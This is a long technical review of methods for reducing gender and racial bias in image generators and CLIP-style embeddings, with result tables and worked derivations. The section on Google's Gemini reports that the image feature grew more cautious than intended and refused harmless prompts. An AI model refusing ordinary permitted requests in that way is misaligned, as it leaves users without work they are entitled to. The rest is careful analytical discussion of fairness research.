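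Training updated only small LoRA matrices in the text encoder. It used 1,000 occupations and took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors. Testing used 50 other occupations. For each prompt, the bias score is the average difference between the shares of any two groups. The table shows a model trained for equal shares of gender and race together. The free-form prompts are 40 captions from the web, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting."

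| Attribute | Highest possible score | Unseen occupations, before / after | Free-form prompts, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.16 | 0.60 / 0.32 |
| Race, four groups | 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.09 | 0.39 / 0.30 |
| Gender and race combined | 0.25 | 0.21 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.14 |

(The published value for the first free-form score is 1.60, which the measure cannot reach, so 0.60 is the likely figure.)

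A gender score of 0.67 corresponds to an average split of about 84 to 16, and 0.16 to a split of 58 to 42. With 160 pictures per prompt, a balanced generator would score about 0.06 by chance. The correction therefore worked very well on prompts that put new occupations in the training template. On free-form prompts, it removed about half of the gender bias but less than a quarter of the racial bias. For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", the gender score fell only from 0.76 to 0.59.

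Adding words to the prompt was much less effective. A phrase stating that people of any gender can do the job lowered the gender score on unseen occupations only to 0.56.

Shen and colleagues tested an unequal target by setting a target of 25% old people, roughly those aged 40 or over, along with equal shares of each gender and race. The fine-tuned model generated 24.8% old people, compared with 20.2% for the original model, which generated only old people as senators. They set the age target within each combination of gender and race because setting each share separately would have allowed the generator to make all the young people White women and all the old people Black men.

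Training the U-Net, the part of the generator that removes noise, gave a gender score of 0.22, almost the same as training the text encoder (0.23). But it sometimes damaged skin texture, and it produced faces that the classifier labeled as one gender and a human viewer saw as the other. The training had partly fit the generator to the classifier's errors. For this reason, Shen and colleagues recommend training the text encoder or the prompt instead. Training just five vectors placed in front of the prompt gave a score of 0.24.

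Runway's *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* describes the simpler approach of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on generated pictures of people with varied skin tones and genders. It reports that a group fairness measure improved by 150% for skin tone and 98% for gender. This approach needs no classifier during training, but the developer can set the target only through the mix of training pictures.

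### Rewarding a varied set of pictures

The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a U-Net that receives the text through separate cross-attention layers. Newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 are diffusion transformers, in which text and image tokens attend to one another in the same layers.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, fine-tuned two such models with a reward for sets of pictures. For each group, the reward counts only the best example in a set of k pictures, and then it adds up the groups. If a group has probability q, it appears in the set with probability

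1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a generator draws men 90% of the time and each set contains k = 4 images. A set almost always includes a man, but includes a woman only 34% of the time. Adding a first woman to a set raises the reward a lot, while adding another man raises it very little, so training moves probability towards women until the shares are equal. With k = 1, the total reward is the same whatever the shares are, so training has no incentive to change them.

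The researchers scored balance from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares) on 200 unseen occupation prompts. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the race score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 according to one classifier and from 0.29 to 0.64 according to another. Measured image quality and fit to the prompt did not fall. The improvement on FLUX.1 was smaller, between 0.07 and 0.19. Before fine-tuning, the two classifiers' scores for Stable Diffusion differed by 0.2, more than the gain on FLUX.1.

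This score can also miss stereotypes because it pools the pictures from all prompts. A generator that drew only women as nurses and only men as surgeons could get a perfect gender score. Onoda and colleagues also report how many groups appear among the pictures for each prompt, which would reveal such a pattern.

### Finding the layers that set gender and race

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that contribute to stereotypes in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 before trying to correct them. They generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, with prompts that differed only in gender or race. They then repeated the first generation, but during the first 30% of the process they replaced only the picture part of one layer's output with the same part from the second generation. If the result looked more like the second picture, that layer helped to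 determine the gender or race shown.

The layers that stood out were 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1, and 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Attention patterns suggest that early layers set the rough layout, middle ones such as layer 18 bring in the meaning of the gender or race word, and late ones spread it over the whole picture. In Stable Diffusion 3, the internal representation of a neutral prompt also soon moved towards that of the stereotypical prompt, apparently because the emerging picture influenced it.

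The tracing experiment shows where an explicit word such as "female" takes effect. The same layers may plausibly be where the model turns a neutral "nurse" into a woman, but the experiment does not test this directly. The measure also compares whole pictures, so a layer that controls layout can score highly for reasons unrelated to gender.

The correction, FairFlow, leaves all the weights unchanged. For each group, training finds one vector per selected layer that moves the picture's features towards those of a prompt that names the group. During generation, FairFlow adds the vectors at those layers in the first 30% of the process and scales the features back to their original length:

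new features = (features + α × vector), rescaled

A larger α gives a stronger correction but lowers image quality. The developer sets the target distribution by choosing how often to apply each group's vector.

The test used 100 occupations with six starting noises each. The balance score is the same as above, and for gender it equals twice the share of the rarer gender. An automatic rating measures image quality, and higher values are better.

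| Method | Gender, FLUX.1 | Race, FLUX.1 | Gender, SD 3 | Race, SD 3 | Image quality, SD 3 (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.749 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.484 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.748 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.719 |
| BiasNeuron (changes weights) | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
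| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.739 |

On FLUX.1, the rarer gender's share rose from about 4% to 30%, still far from half. FairFlow added 0.056 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with six seconds for Fair Diffusion. For combinations of gender and race on Stable Diffusion 3, however, Weak Guidance had slightly better balance than FairFlow (0.508 against 0.494) and clearly better image quality.

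A control experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 weakens the claim that the stereotype is confined to a few layers. Vectors at randomly chosen layers still achieved about two thirds of FairFlow's improvement on both measures, with a gender score of 0.430 and a race score of 0.506. The selected layers work better than others, but vectors at many layers can reduce the stereotype.

### A correction with nothing to train

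Kim and colleagues' method changes the prompt's embedding during generation and needs no vectors prepared in advance. At intervals, it estimates the finished image and uses CLIP to measure whether that estimate is closer to "a male person" or "a female person". It then adjusts the embedding to move the image towards its assigned gender. A second objective keeps the profession recognisable, and a penalty discourages large changes.

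On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this method lowered a score for unequal shares from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. LightFair, which requires training, reached 0.33 for gender and 0.40 for race. Nearly all of the improvement came from repeated adjustments, while a single adjustment at the start had almost no effect.

These figures cannot be compared with FairFlow's, because the generators and scores differ and Kim and colleagues tested only six professions. A developer can apply the training-free method to a new group by writing a description of it, while FairFlow needs new vectors for each group and each model. But FairFlow does its computation once, whereas the training-free method must calculate gradients for every picture. The training-free method also relies on how CLIP represents men and women, which may include clothing, so it could change what people wear along with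 their gender. Its race-corrected pictures resembled the originals less than LightFair's did (a similarity of 70 versus 77).

### Changes to houses, clothes and poses

A correction should change who appears and leave the rest of the picture alone. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, found that this often fails. For "face of successful man with his house", two existing methods produced more Black and Indian men but also changed the material and style of the houses, some of which looked run-down. This introduced a link between race and poverty that a count of faces would miss.

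One method trains a small module that adds the features of a group, such as "female", inside the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. During training, a mask marks the person in each picture, and a penalty reduces the module's effect outside the mask. When someone generates an image, the method picks a group at random with equal probability and applies its module, without needing a mask.

The researchers compared corrected pictures with originals generated from the same starting noise, using prompts that name both an occupation and a background. The deviation score is 0 when all groups appear in equal shares and 1 when only one group appears. The similarity score covers the whole picture, including items such as a doctor's stethoscope or white coat.

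| Method | Gender deviation | Similarity (gender) | Race deviation | Similarity (race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.49 | 0.747 | 0.41 | 0.801 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.857 | 0.37 | 0.771 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.31 | 0.618 | 0.23 | 0.584 |
| Park and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.941 | 0.06 | 0.958 |

The masked method had the best balance and changed the pictures least. For gender, the deviation score is calculated in the same way as the bias score of Shen and colleagues, so the table also provides an outside test of their method. Their method removed only about a fifth of the gender bias here, far less than in their own test, which used the template from training.

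The original scene can also contain a stereotype, so high similarity to it is not always desirable. Chakraborty and colleagues generated men and women in the same jobs from the same starting noise, naming the gender in the prompt. The generators drew the requested gender, but the men tended to do the work while the women posed for the camera. This difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and it was larger for occupations with few women. Women also looked younger in better-paid jobs, and generating equal numbers of men and women would not change any of these patterns.

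To find such differences without listing them in advance, the researchers had a vision-language model describe each picture without mentioning gender. They grouped the phrases in these descriptions into concepts, such as holding a tool, and compared how often each concept applied to men and to women.

Their remedy uses the fact that a generator settles the layout in its first steps. For those steps, it follows the average of two predictions:

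early prediction = ½ × prediction for "man" + ½ × prediction for "woman"

In the early steps, the generator produces a layout that isn't tied to either gender. It then follows the prompt as written, so a male and a female engineer both end up at the machine. In four generators, this reduced the gap between genders in poses, activities and objects by 79 to 97%, kept the requested gender in at least 95% of pictures and increased computation by about a fifth. Following the opposite gender in the early steps and switching later worked badly, producing the requested gender in as few as half of the pictures.

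### When the prompt already fixes the answer

Developers can apply a target distribution too widely, as Google did with its Gemini app. In February 2024, about three weeks after the app gained a feature for generating people, users were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and by an apparent refusal to draw White people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google paused the feature and published an explanation the next day, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports.

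Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained Gemini's failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to return a range of people, and a prompt that named a particular kind of person, or a cultural or historical setting, to return exactly that. Raghavan gives two causes. Google had tuned the feature to vary the people it showed, but had not allowed for prompts where variety is plainly wrong. The model also became far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

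Google attributes the historical errors to a deliberate adjustment for diversity, but it is unclear what that adjustment changed. Raghavan writes that Google "tuned" the feature, which was built on Imagen 2, and does not mention prompt rewriting. Tuning the feature could mean fine-tuning the image model, instructing the chatbot to add ethnicities to prompts, or both. The refusals probably came from the chatbot or a filter, since an image model alone does not decline requests in words, but Raghavan does not confirm this.

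Prompt rewriting and fine-tuning could both lead an image generator to draw a Black Nazi soldier. Rewriting does so if it adds a random ethnicity to every prompt that mentions a person. Fine-tuning could do so by generalising too far. Shen and colleagues trained on one template for occupations, and the new demographic mix partly carried over to prompts for oil paintings and bartenders. This helps with occupations missing from the training set, but it would be harmful in a picture of a Nazi soldier in 1943. The fine-tuned model still followed an explicit word in the prompt, drawing only women when asked for a painting of a woman, though more of them were Asian than before.

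*EquiSteer* builds this distinction into its goal, which is to change the results for "a photo of a doctor" but not for "a photo of a male doctor". A check for gender and race words would not have been enough for Gemini, because "a German soldier in 1943" contains none. The system also has to account for which people are plausible in the setting. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer could weaken FairFlow for prompts that depend on facts, but they report no test of this.

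## Why removing one association can strengthen another

Weakening a CLIP-style model's gender association can strengthen its racial one. Researchers call this the whac-a-mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. In *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi gives the example of a search for pictures of clinical staff, where removing racial bias could amplify gender bias.

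*Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent et al., 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why removing one association by projection can strengthen another. Projection removes the part of an embedding that lies along chosen directions. The paper also proposes a replacement for projection.

### What projection does to the rest of an embedding

Projection was used on word embeddings before CLIP existed. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used it to measure how much gender contributes to the similarity between two words. The measure removes the gender part of both embeddings, rescales what is left to length 1 and compares the words again. By this measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

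Rescaling also happens implicitly whenever a model compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. Gerych and colleagues use it to define the bias of a query v between two groups with embeddings d₁ and d₂:

bias = cos(v, d₁) − cos(v, d₂)

For race, d₁ and d₂ could be the average embeddings of pictures of White and Black people. Let Pv be the part of v that lies along the gender directions. Projection replaces v with v − Pv. If d₁ and d₂ have length 1, the race bias before and after is

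old bias = v·(d₁ − d₂) / ‖v‖

new bias = (v − Pv)·(d₁ − d₂) / ‖v − Pv‖

Expressing the new bias in terms of the old one gives two terms:

new bias = (‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖) × old bias − Pv·(d₁ − d₂) / ‖v − Pv‖

The fraction in the first term is greater than 1 if v has any gender part, because Pv and v − Pv are at right angles and so, by Pythagoras, v − Pv is shorter than v. The second term subtracts what the gender part contributed to the race bias. It is zero if the race directions are at right angles to the gender directions, and projection then always increases the race bias.

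Suppose v has length 1 and its gender part has length 0.6. Projecting out the gender part leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. If race is at right angles to gender, projection doesn't change the race part of v, but rescaling the vector to length 1 increases a race gap of 0.30 to 0.30/0.8 = 0.375, or by 25%.

If the directions are not at right angles, the result depends on how much of the original gap came from the gender part:

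| Contribution of the gender part to the race gap of 0.30 | Race gap after projection |
|---|---|
| −0.10 (it was offsetting the gap) | 0.50 |
| 0 (right angles) | 0.375 |
| 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 |

Projection therefore reduces the race gap only if the gender part contributed more than a fifth of it. Gerych and colleagues expect near-right angles to be common because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In their face datasets, the average similarity between gender and race directions was at most 0.026. It reached 0.23 between the directions for season, colour and gender of clothes in a fashion dataset.

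### A rise in racial skew after a gender correction

Two years earlier, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, had measured such a side effect on FairFace. Their method corrects each query separately, in two steps:

1. A language model writes versions of the query that name a group, such as "a photo of a male nurse". The method removes the directions that lead from the query to these versions, along with general prompts such as "a picture of a man".
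2. From a reference collection with gender labels, the method picks the 100 most relevant pictures of each gender. It then makes the smallest change that gives the query the same average similarity to both sets.

The method worked well on gender, the attribute it targeted. For negative words such as "terrorist", it lowered the maximum gender skew from 0.300 to 0.086 in a larger CLIP model and from 0.338 to 0.080 in a smaller one. Plain projection lowered the skew to 0.155 in the larger model but raised it to 0.520 in the smaller one, worsening the bias it was meant to reduce.

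The researchers then corrected queries about hair colour for gender and measured racial skew.

| Correction for gender | Racial skew, as published |
|---|---|
| None | 0.155 |
| Projection | 0.211 |
| Projection, calibrated | 0.226 |
| BendVLM, first step only | 0.223 |
| BendVLM, second step only | 0.146 |
| BendVLM, both steps | 0.193 |

These values are probably Kullback–Leibler divergences, listed in the wrong column of the paper's results. The paper defines the divergence as a weighted average of the groups' skews, so it cannot exceed the largest skew, but the values listed as divergences are higher than those listed as maximum skews. If the two columns were swapped, the maximum skew rose from 0.606 to 0.826 with projection, and the most over-represented racial group went from 1.8 to 2.3 times its due share. The maximum skew rose by 36% on either reading.

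Whether racial skew rises depends on which directions a projection removes. Gerych and colleagues attribute the rise to the projection in the first step, because the second step alone did not increase racial skew. But for two genders, their formula for the second step is also a projection, which removes the part of the query along the difference between the average male picture and the average female picture.

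### From similarities to search results

The derivation is about similarities, but skew depends on the order of the search results. Rescaling a query doesn't change that order, because it multiplies the query's similarity to every picture by the same factor. The amplification factor therefore cannot by itself explain the rise in racial skew.

Removing gender's effect on the scores can increase racial skew because race then accounts for more of the remaining variation. Suppose the average scores of two racial groups differ by 0.3, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. If gender independently contributes a standard deviation of 0.3, removing its effect reduces the standard deviation within each group to √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4. The unchanged gap between the averages is now 0.75 standard deviations, up from 0.6, which is enough to change who appears at the top of the list.

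In classification, the model compares one picture with several prompts. Projection may rescale each prompt by a different factor, which can change the model's choice.

The factor also depends heavily on which directions are removed. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* reports similarities of 0.77 to 0.85 between CLIP's embeddings of prompts about hair colour and of prompts about men or women. Removing a direction with a similarity of 0.8 leaves 60% of the length, which gives a factor of 1.67. Most of that similarity probably comes from what all prompts about people have in common. It cannot come from gender, since each hair colour is close to both men and women. Similarities between texts and pictures are much lower in CLIP, often around 0.3, and removing a direction with that similarity gives a factor of only 1.05.

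Removing whole group embeddings, which also discards general content, could reorder the results in ways that have nothing to do with the amplification factor.

### Rotating the embedding instead

The replacement that Gerych and colleagues propose is called WRING, short for Weighted Rotational Debiasing. It removes the gender part and puts back a neutral part of the same length:

new v = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖ w

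Here w has length 1, lies in the span of the gender directions, and is equally similar to each group's direction. The effect is to rotate the gender part until it favours neither group.

Suppose the directions for men and women are at right angles, and a query has a similarity of 0.6 to men and 0 to women. After the rotation, its similarity to each is 0.42. The gender part still has length 0.6, so the whole embedding still has length 1, and a race gap of 0.30, measured along a direction at right angles to both gender directions, does not change.

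When the attributes overlap, the race gap can still change. For a query of length 1, it becomes

new bias = old bias − Pv·(d₁ − d₂) + ‖Pv‖ w·(d₁ − d₂)

The last two terms often partly cancel, but not always. In tests on artificial data with overlapping attributes, rotation increased the other bias less than projection did.

Keeping an embedding's length constant is not enough to prevent amplification. *IsoAct* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a later correction that also preserves length. It moves the embedding's value towards neutral along one direction at a time and stretches the rest to restore the length. If the gender value goes from 0.6 to 0, the rest grows from 0.8 to 1, the same factor of 1.25 as with projection. WRING avoids this because its gender space has at least two dimensions, so the removed length can stay inside that space. The clearest gains from IsoAct came from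 data on the positions of molecules bound to proteins, not from face embeddings.

After projection, Zhao and colleagues also add a neutral component to keep the embeddings close to the region they normally occupy, without restoring the differences between groups.

### What rotation changed in searches

Gerych and colleagues compared rotation with projection on faces from FairFace and CelebA and on pictures of dogs. In each test, they corrected for one attribute, such as gender or a dog's breed, and measured the bias for another, such as race or the background. For faces, the queries were words about appearance, behaviour and portrayal in the media. They defined bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset.

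Their main measure of side effects is

change = |bias before − bias after| / bias before

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a fall of 20% counts the same as a rise of 20%. This measure suits the aim of leaving other attributes unchanged, but it cannot show whether projection makes other biases worse. An appendix gives the signed changes, averaged over the three datasets. The table shows the results for directions calculated from pictures.

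| Model | Correction | Bias, targeted attribute | Signed change, untargeted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, larger | None | 0.167 | – |
| CLIP, larger | Projection | 0.048 | +26.7% (± 17.4) |
| CLIP, larger | Rotation | 0.048 | +0.4% (± 4.3) |
| CLIP, smaller | None | 0.135 | – |
| CLIP, smaller | Projection | 0.047 | +20.8% (± 20.5) |
| CLIP, smaller | Rotation | 0.045 | −1.5% (± 3.4) |
| OpenCLIP | None | 0.145 | – |
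| OpenCLIP | Projection | 0.040 | +5.3% (± 16.4) |
| OpenCLIP | Rotation | 0.044 | +1.6% (± 2.4) |

Both corrections removed about 70% of the targeted bias. Projection increased the other bias on average in all three models, but its effect varied widely. In OpenCLIP, the average increase was small compared with the spread. Rotation had almost no average effect on the other bias, and its effect varied much less.

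Individual results can be much worse than the averages. On CelebA, correcting the larger CLIP model for race by projection changed its gender bias for words about behaviour by 20.5 percentage points. The gender bias had been 17.7 points beforehand and cannot fall below zero, so it must have more than doubled. With rotation, the change was 0.5 points. (CelebA has no race labels, so the researchers used CLIP's own guesses, limited to White and Black.)

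Neither correction worked well with directions calculated from text. In the larger CLIP model, the targeted bias fell only to about 0.15, and in the other two models it rose slightly. The side effects were negligible, but small side effects don't make a correction successful if it leaves the targeted bias in place.

Some of rotation's advantage probably comes from preserving general content. Average pictures of men and of women share a lot because both show people. Suppose the part of a query that lies in the gender space has a length of 0.24 along what the two averages share and 0.07 along their difference. Projection removes both. Rotation removes the 0.07 and lengthens the shared part to 0.25. Removing only the difference between the averages, as BendVLM's second step does for two genders, would affect the search results in nearly the same way as rotation. *Wring Out the Bias* does not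 test this simpler projection by itself, so its results do not show that rotation is necessary.

Rotation mostly had little effect on ordinary search accuracy. Gerych and colleagues searched a fashion dataset for tops and for lower-body clothing such as trousers, after correcting for colour, gender or season. With picture-based directions, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, or rose, in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the other, OpenCLIP's accuracy for tops fell from 81% to 63% after a correction for colour.

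### What happened to accuracy for other attributes

Gerych and colleagues also measured how well CLIP recognised hair colour in CelebA after a correction for gender. The methods they tested included FairerCLIP (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024), which trains one function for image embeddings and another for text embeddings. The training objective rewards embeddings that carry information about the target label (here hair colour), are independent of the sensitive attribute, and agree between images and texts.

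Each cell in the table shows worst-group accuracy, followed by the accuracy gap between groups in percentage points.

| Correction for gender | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% / 17.0 | 87.4% / 1.6 | 86.4% / 5.3 | 85.9% / 5.0 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8% / 11.7 | 82.7% / 13.5 | 83.3% / 12.8 | 84.2% / 13.5 |
| Projection | 78.9% / 11.9 | 85.1% / 5.1 | 85.3% / 6.4 | 84.6% / 7.3 |
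| Rotation | 80.6% / 9.2 | 85.6% / 4.1 | 85.0% / 8.9 | 85.2% / 5.2 |

FairerCLIP raised worst-group accuracy for gender the most, by 12 points, but it also widened the age gap from 1.6 to 13.5 points. If the gap is the difference between the best and worst groups, accuracy for the better-served age group rose from about 89% to 96%, while accuracy for the other group fell by almost five points. Most of the widening therefore came from the better-served group's gain. Skin tone and nose shape show the same pattern. This is probably because FairerCLIP's objective discourages dependence on gender but does not limit dependence on age or skin tone.

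Dehdashtian and colleagues had reported a similar improvement for gender on this task using FairerCLIP, from 72.8% to 86.1%, with a slight rise in average accuracy. Their test divided people only by gender, so it could not have revealed the effect on age. Gerych and colleagues describe FairerCLIP as requiring labels, but Dehdashtian and colleagues reached 86.1% by training on CLIP's own predictions of hair colour and gender, and needed true gender labels only to choose the settings.

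Rotation had side effects too, widening all three untargeted gaps. The skin tone gap grew from 5.3 to 8.9 points, more than with projection. Worst-group accuracy for skin tone fell by only 1.4 points, so most of this increase also comes from higher accuracy for the better-served group. Gerych and colleagues emphasise that rotation keeps worst-group accuracy for the untargeted attributes close to the original, but projection does too, and the two methods differ by less than one point on each attribute. The table gives no margins of error and covers a single task, so it supports rotation much less strongly than the search results do.

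### When two attributes overlap

The directions for gender and race were almost at right angles in the face datasets, but other pairs of attributes overlap much more. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested frozen CLIP embeddings on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures. In the training pictures, two spurious cues, the background and another object in the scene, usually match the type of car. The directions for these cues had a similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves about 81% of the other's length.

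A simple classifier trained on the original embeddings had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. After PRISM, a projection method that asks a language model which cues are spurious, this fell to 3.2%. Mertia and colleagues then gave PRISM the two correct cues, but worst-group accuracy was still only 17.7%.

They suspect that the classifier came to rely on whatever remained of the overlapping cue. Their figures better fit another of their explanations, that projection also removed information about the cars. If the classifier had merely swapped one cue for the other, it should have become more robust to changes in the cue it dropped. Instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.6% to 49.2% when the background changed and from 65.3% to 45.2% when the object changed, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.9%.

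The paper's own method looks for pairs of pictures that show different types of car but have very similar embeddings, so it does not need a list of cues. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared at least one spurious cue, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then trains a single matrix that pushes such pairs apart and pulls dissimilar pictures of the same class together. A classifier trained on the resulting embeddings had a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%.

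This method avoids a basic difficulty with both projection and rotation, which is that nobody can list every attribute in advance. But it needs class labels for a fixed task, so it cannot correct an open-ended search engine. It also needs some training pictures that break the pattern. On a face dataset where the task was to recognise age and a demographic cue was spurious, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% when 0.5% of the pictures broke the pattern and 95.9% when 5% did.

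### Whether the proof applies to fine-tuning

The proof concerns a fixed operation on finished embeddings. Fine-tuning instead changes a model's weights gradually to reduce a loss, and no similar formula determines what happens to the other attributes. CLIP-style models scale their embeddings to length 1, so if training shrinks the gender component, other components must grow. These could represent race or occupation, especially occupation if the training rewards a better match between pictures and captions.

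A classifier's final layer has no such constraint. In the earlier nurse example, refitting removed the weight for gender without changing the weight for clothing. Rescaling therefore does not explain why trained corrections sometimes have side effects. For example, DeAR increased the race skew in FLAVA, and trained classifiers stopped using one shortcut but relied more on another. In classifiers, a more likely cause is that the training data still rewards using the uncorrected cue.

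## Side effects on other groups and attributes after training

Training can also reduce one bias while increasing another, although it has no rescaling step that forces this. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), a study of language models, reviews earlier work on this effect in other kinds of model. In one of the studies it cites, methods that improved fairness for a single attribute reduced it for untargeted attributes in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%. Such counts combine several kinds of side effect, which have different causes and remedies. Another study found that the size of the side effect depends on the method and especially on how strongly the attributes are correlated.

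### When a classifier falls back on another cue

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars pictures by pasting a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, onto a background. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, and so does the second object. The two matches are independent, so both occur in 90.25% of pictures and neither occurs in 0.25%. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

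A ResNet50 with ordinary training was 97.6% accurate on the training mix. The researchers then corrected it using labels for only one of the cues. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed, relative to the training mix, when one or both cues were misleading.

| Training | Labels used | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
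| Refitted final layer | background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Balanced subsample | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Refitted final layer | object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Balanced subsample | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

Every correction shrank the gap for the labelled cue and widened it for the unlabelled one. Li and colleagues conclude that the models came to rely more on the unlabelled cue. But the models also did better every time when both cues were misleading (last column). If they had simply swapped one cue for the other, they should have done about as badly as before in that case.

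Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation in which reliance on the other cue does not grow. In a linear classifier, the correction sets one cue's weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose the nurse classifier from the earlier example uses clothing (weight 2.20), gender (2.94) and whether the person is in a hospital ward (2.94). A positive score means the classifier recognises the person as a nurse.

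| Picture | Score before | Score after correcting for the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurse in a ward | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Male nurse elsewhere | −3.69 | −0.75 |

Before the correction, the ward made up for the nurse being a man. Afterwards the classifier rejects him, even though gender has the same weight as before. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. The classifier still rejects male nurses elsewhere, but by a smaller margin than before. In this model, correcting another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy for a particular group. The classifier starts to misclassify a group if the group's score was positive but no larger than the weight that the correction removed.

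The UrbanCars results for the balanced subsample fit this explanation well. When background labels were used to balance the data, accuracy fell by about 36 points if the object was misleading, whether or not the background was misleading too. The background therefore no longer affected accuracy, so it could no longer help the classifier. The classifier now rejects the male nurse either way, but the distinction affects the remedy. The developer should keep the first correction and also correct for gender.

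Labels for both cues can prevent the side effect. A method that trains a separate output for each combination of cues reduced all three gaps to about two points or less, although accuracy on the training mix fell to 89.0%. Refitting the final layer was much less effective. Even with both kinds of label, it left accuracy 45.2 points lower when both cues were misleading.

Methods that guess the labels can miss one of the cues. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly and then gives more weight to the pictures it misclassified. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, the first model relied mainly on the background, and JTT widened the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3 points. After two passes, the first model relied about equally on both cues, and JTT instead widened the background gap from 15.3 to 23.3 points.

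As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains one final layer for each way of editing the pictures, such as swapping the backgrounds, and another on the unedited pictures. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points and kept accuracy on the training mix at 96.7%. The developer has to know the cues and be able to edit them. Editing is easy in pictures assembled from parts but much harder for gender.

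Their evidence from natural pictures is weaker. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding one to the test pictures raised a ResNet50's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Training against reliance on texture increased that effect to 36 points, but there were only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures.

In Alavi's simulations, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Deep networks trained on pictures showed the same pattern. Editing only half of the training examples weakened the effect, and just 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

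The theory also covers faulty edits, which matter for generated counter-examples. Suppose an editor turns a female nurse into a man but replaces the uniform with a suit, and the picture keeps the label "nurse". The largest share of such errors that still lets the classifier get every group right is

tolerance = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where p is the reliability of the correct cue, R is the total weight of the uncorrected cues and σ turns a score into a probability. If clothing is 90% reliable and one cue with 80% reliability remains, the tolerance is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.8, or 12.5%. If no spurious cue remains, it is 50%. Correcting more cues therefore leaves more room for bad edits.

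This theory does not establish what happens in pretrained models. *MiMu* (2025), a method for correcting several cues in transformers, describes the effects of interactions between these cues as unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reports that it remains unclear how to mitigate such cues when developers pretrain on general data and then fine-tune on a smaller set.

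### Balanced attributes and unbalanced combinations

A dataset can be balanced for each attribute separately and still contain a stereotype. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) gives an example from imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled by activity and place. Men are the majority of people unloading things and of people indoors, but women are the majority of people unloading things indoors. The men tend to unload packages outdoors, while the women tend to unload laundry or dishes indoors.

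The researchers first demonstrated the problem on pictures of handwritten digits, divided into two arbitrary groups. They whitened corner pixels so that each white corner was equally common in both groups, but 80% of the pictures with a certain pair of white corners belonged to one group. In the trained network's predictions, that share rose to 92%. Measures that consider one attribute at a time showed no amplification of bias.

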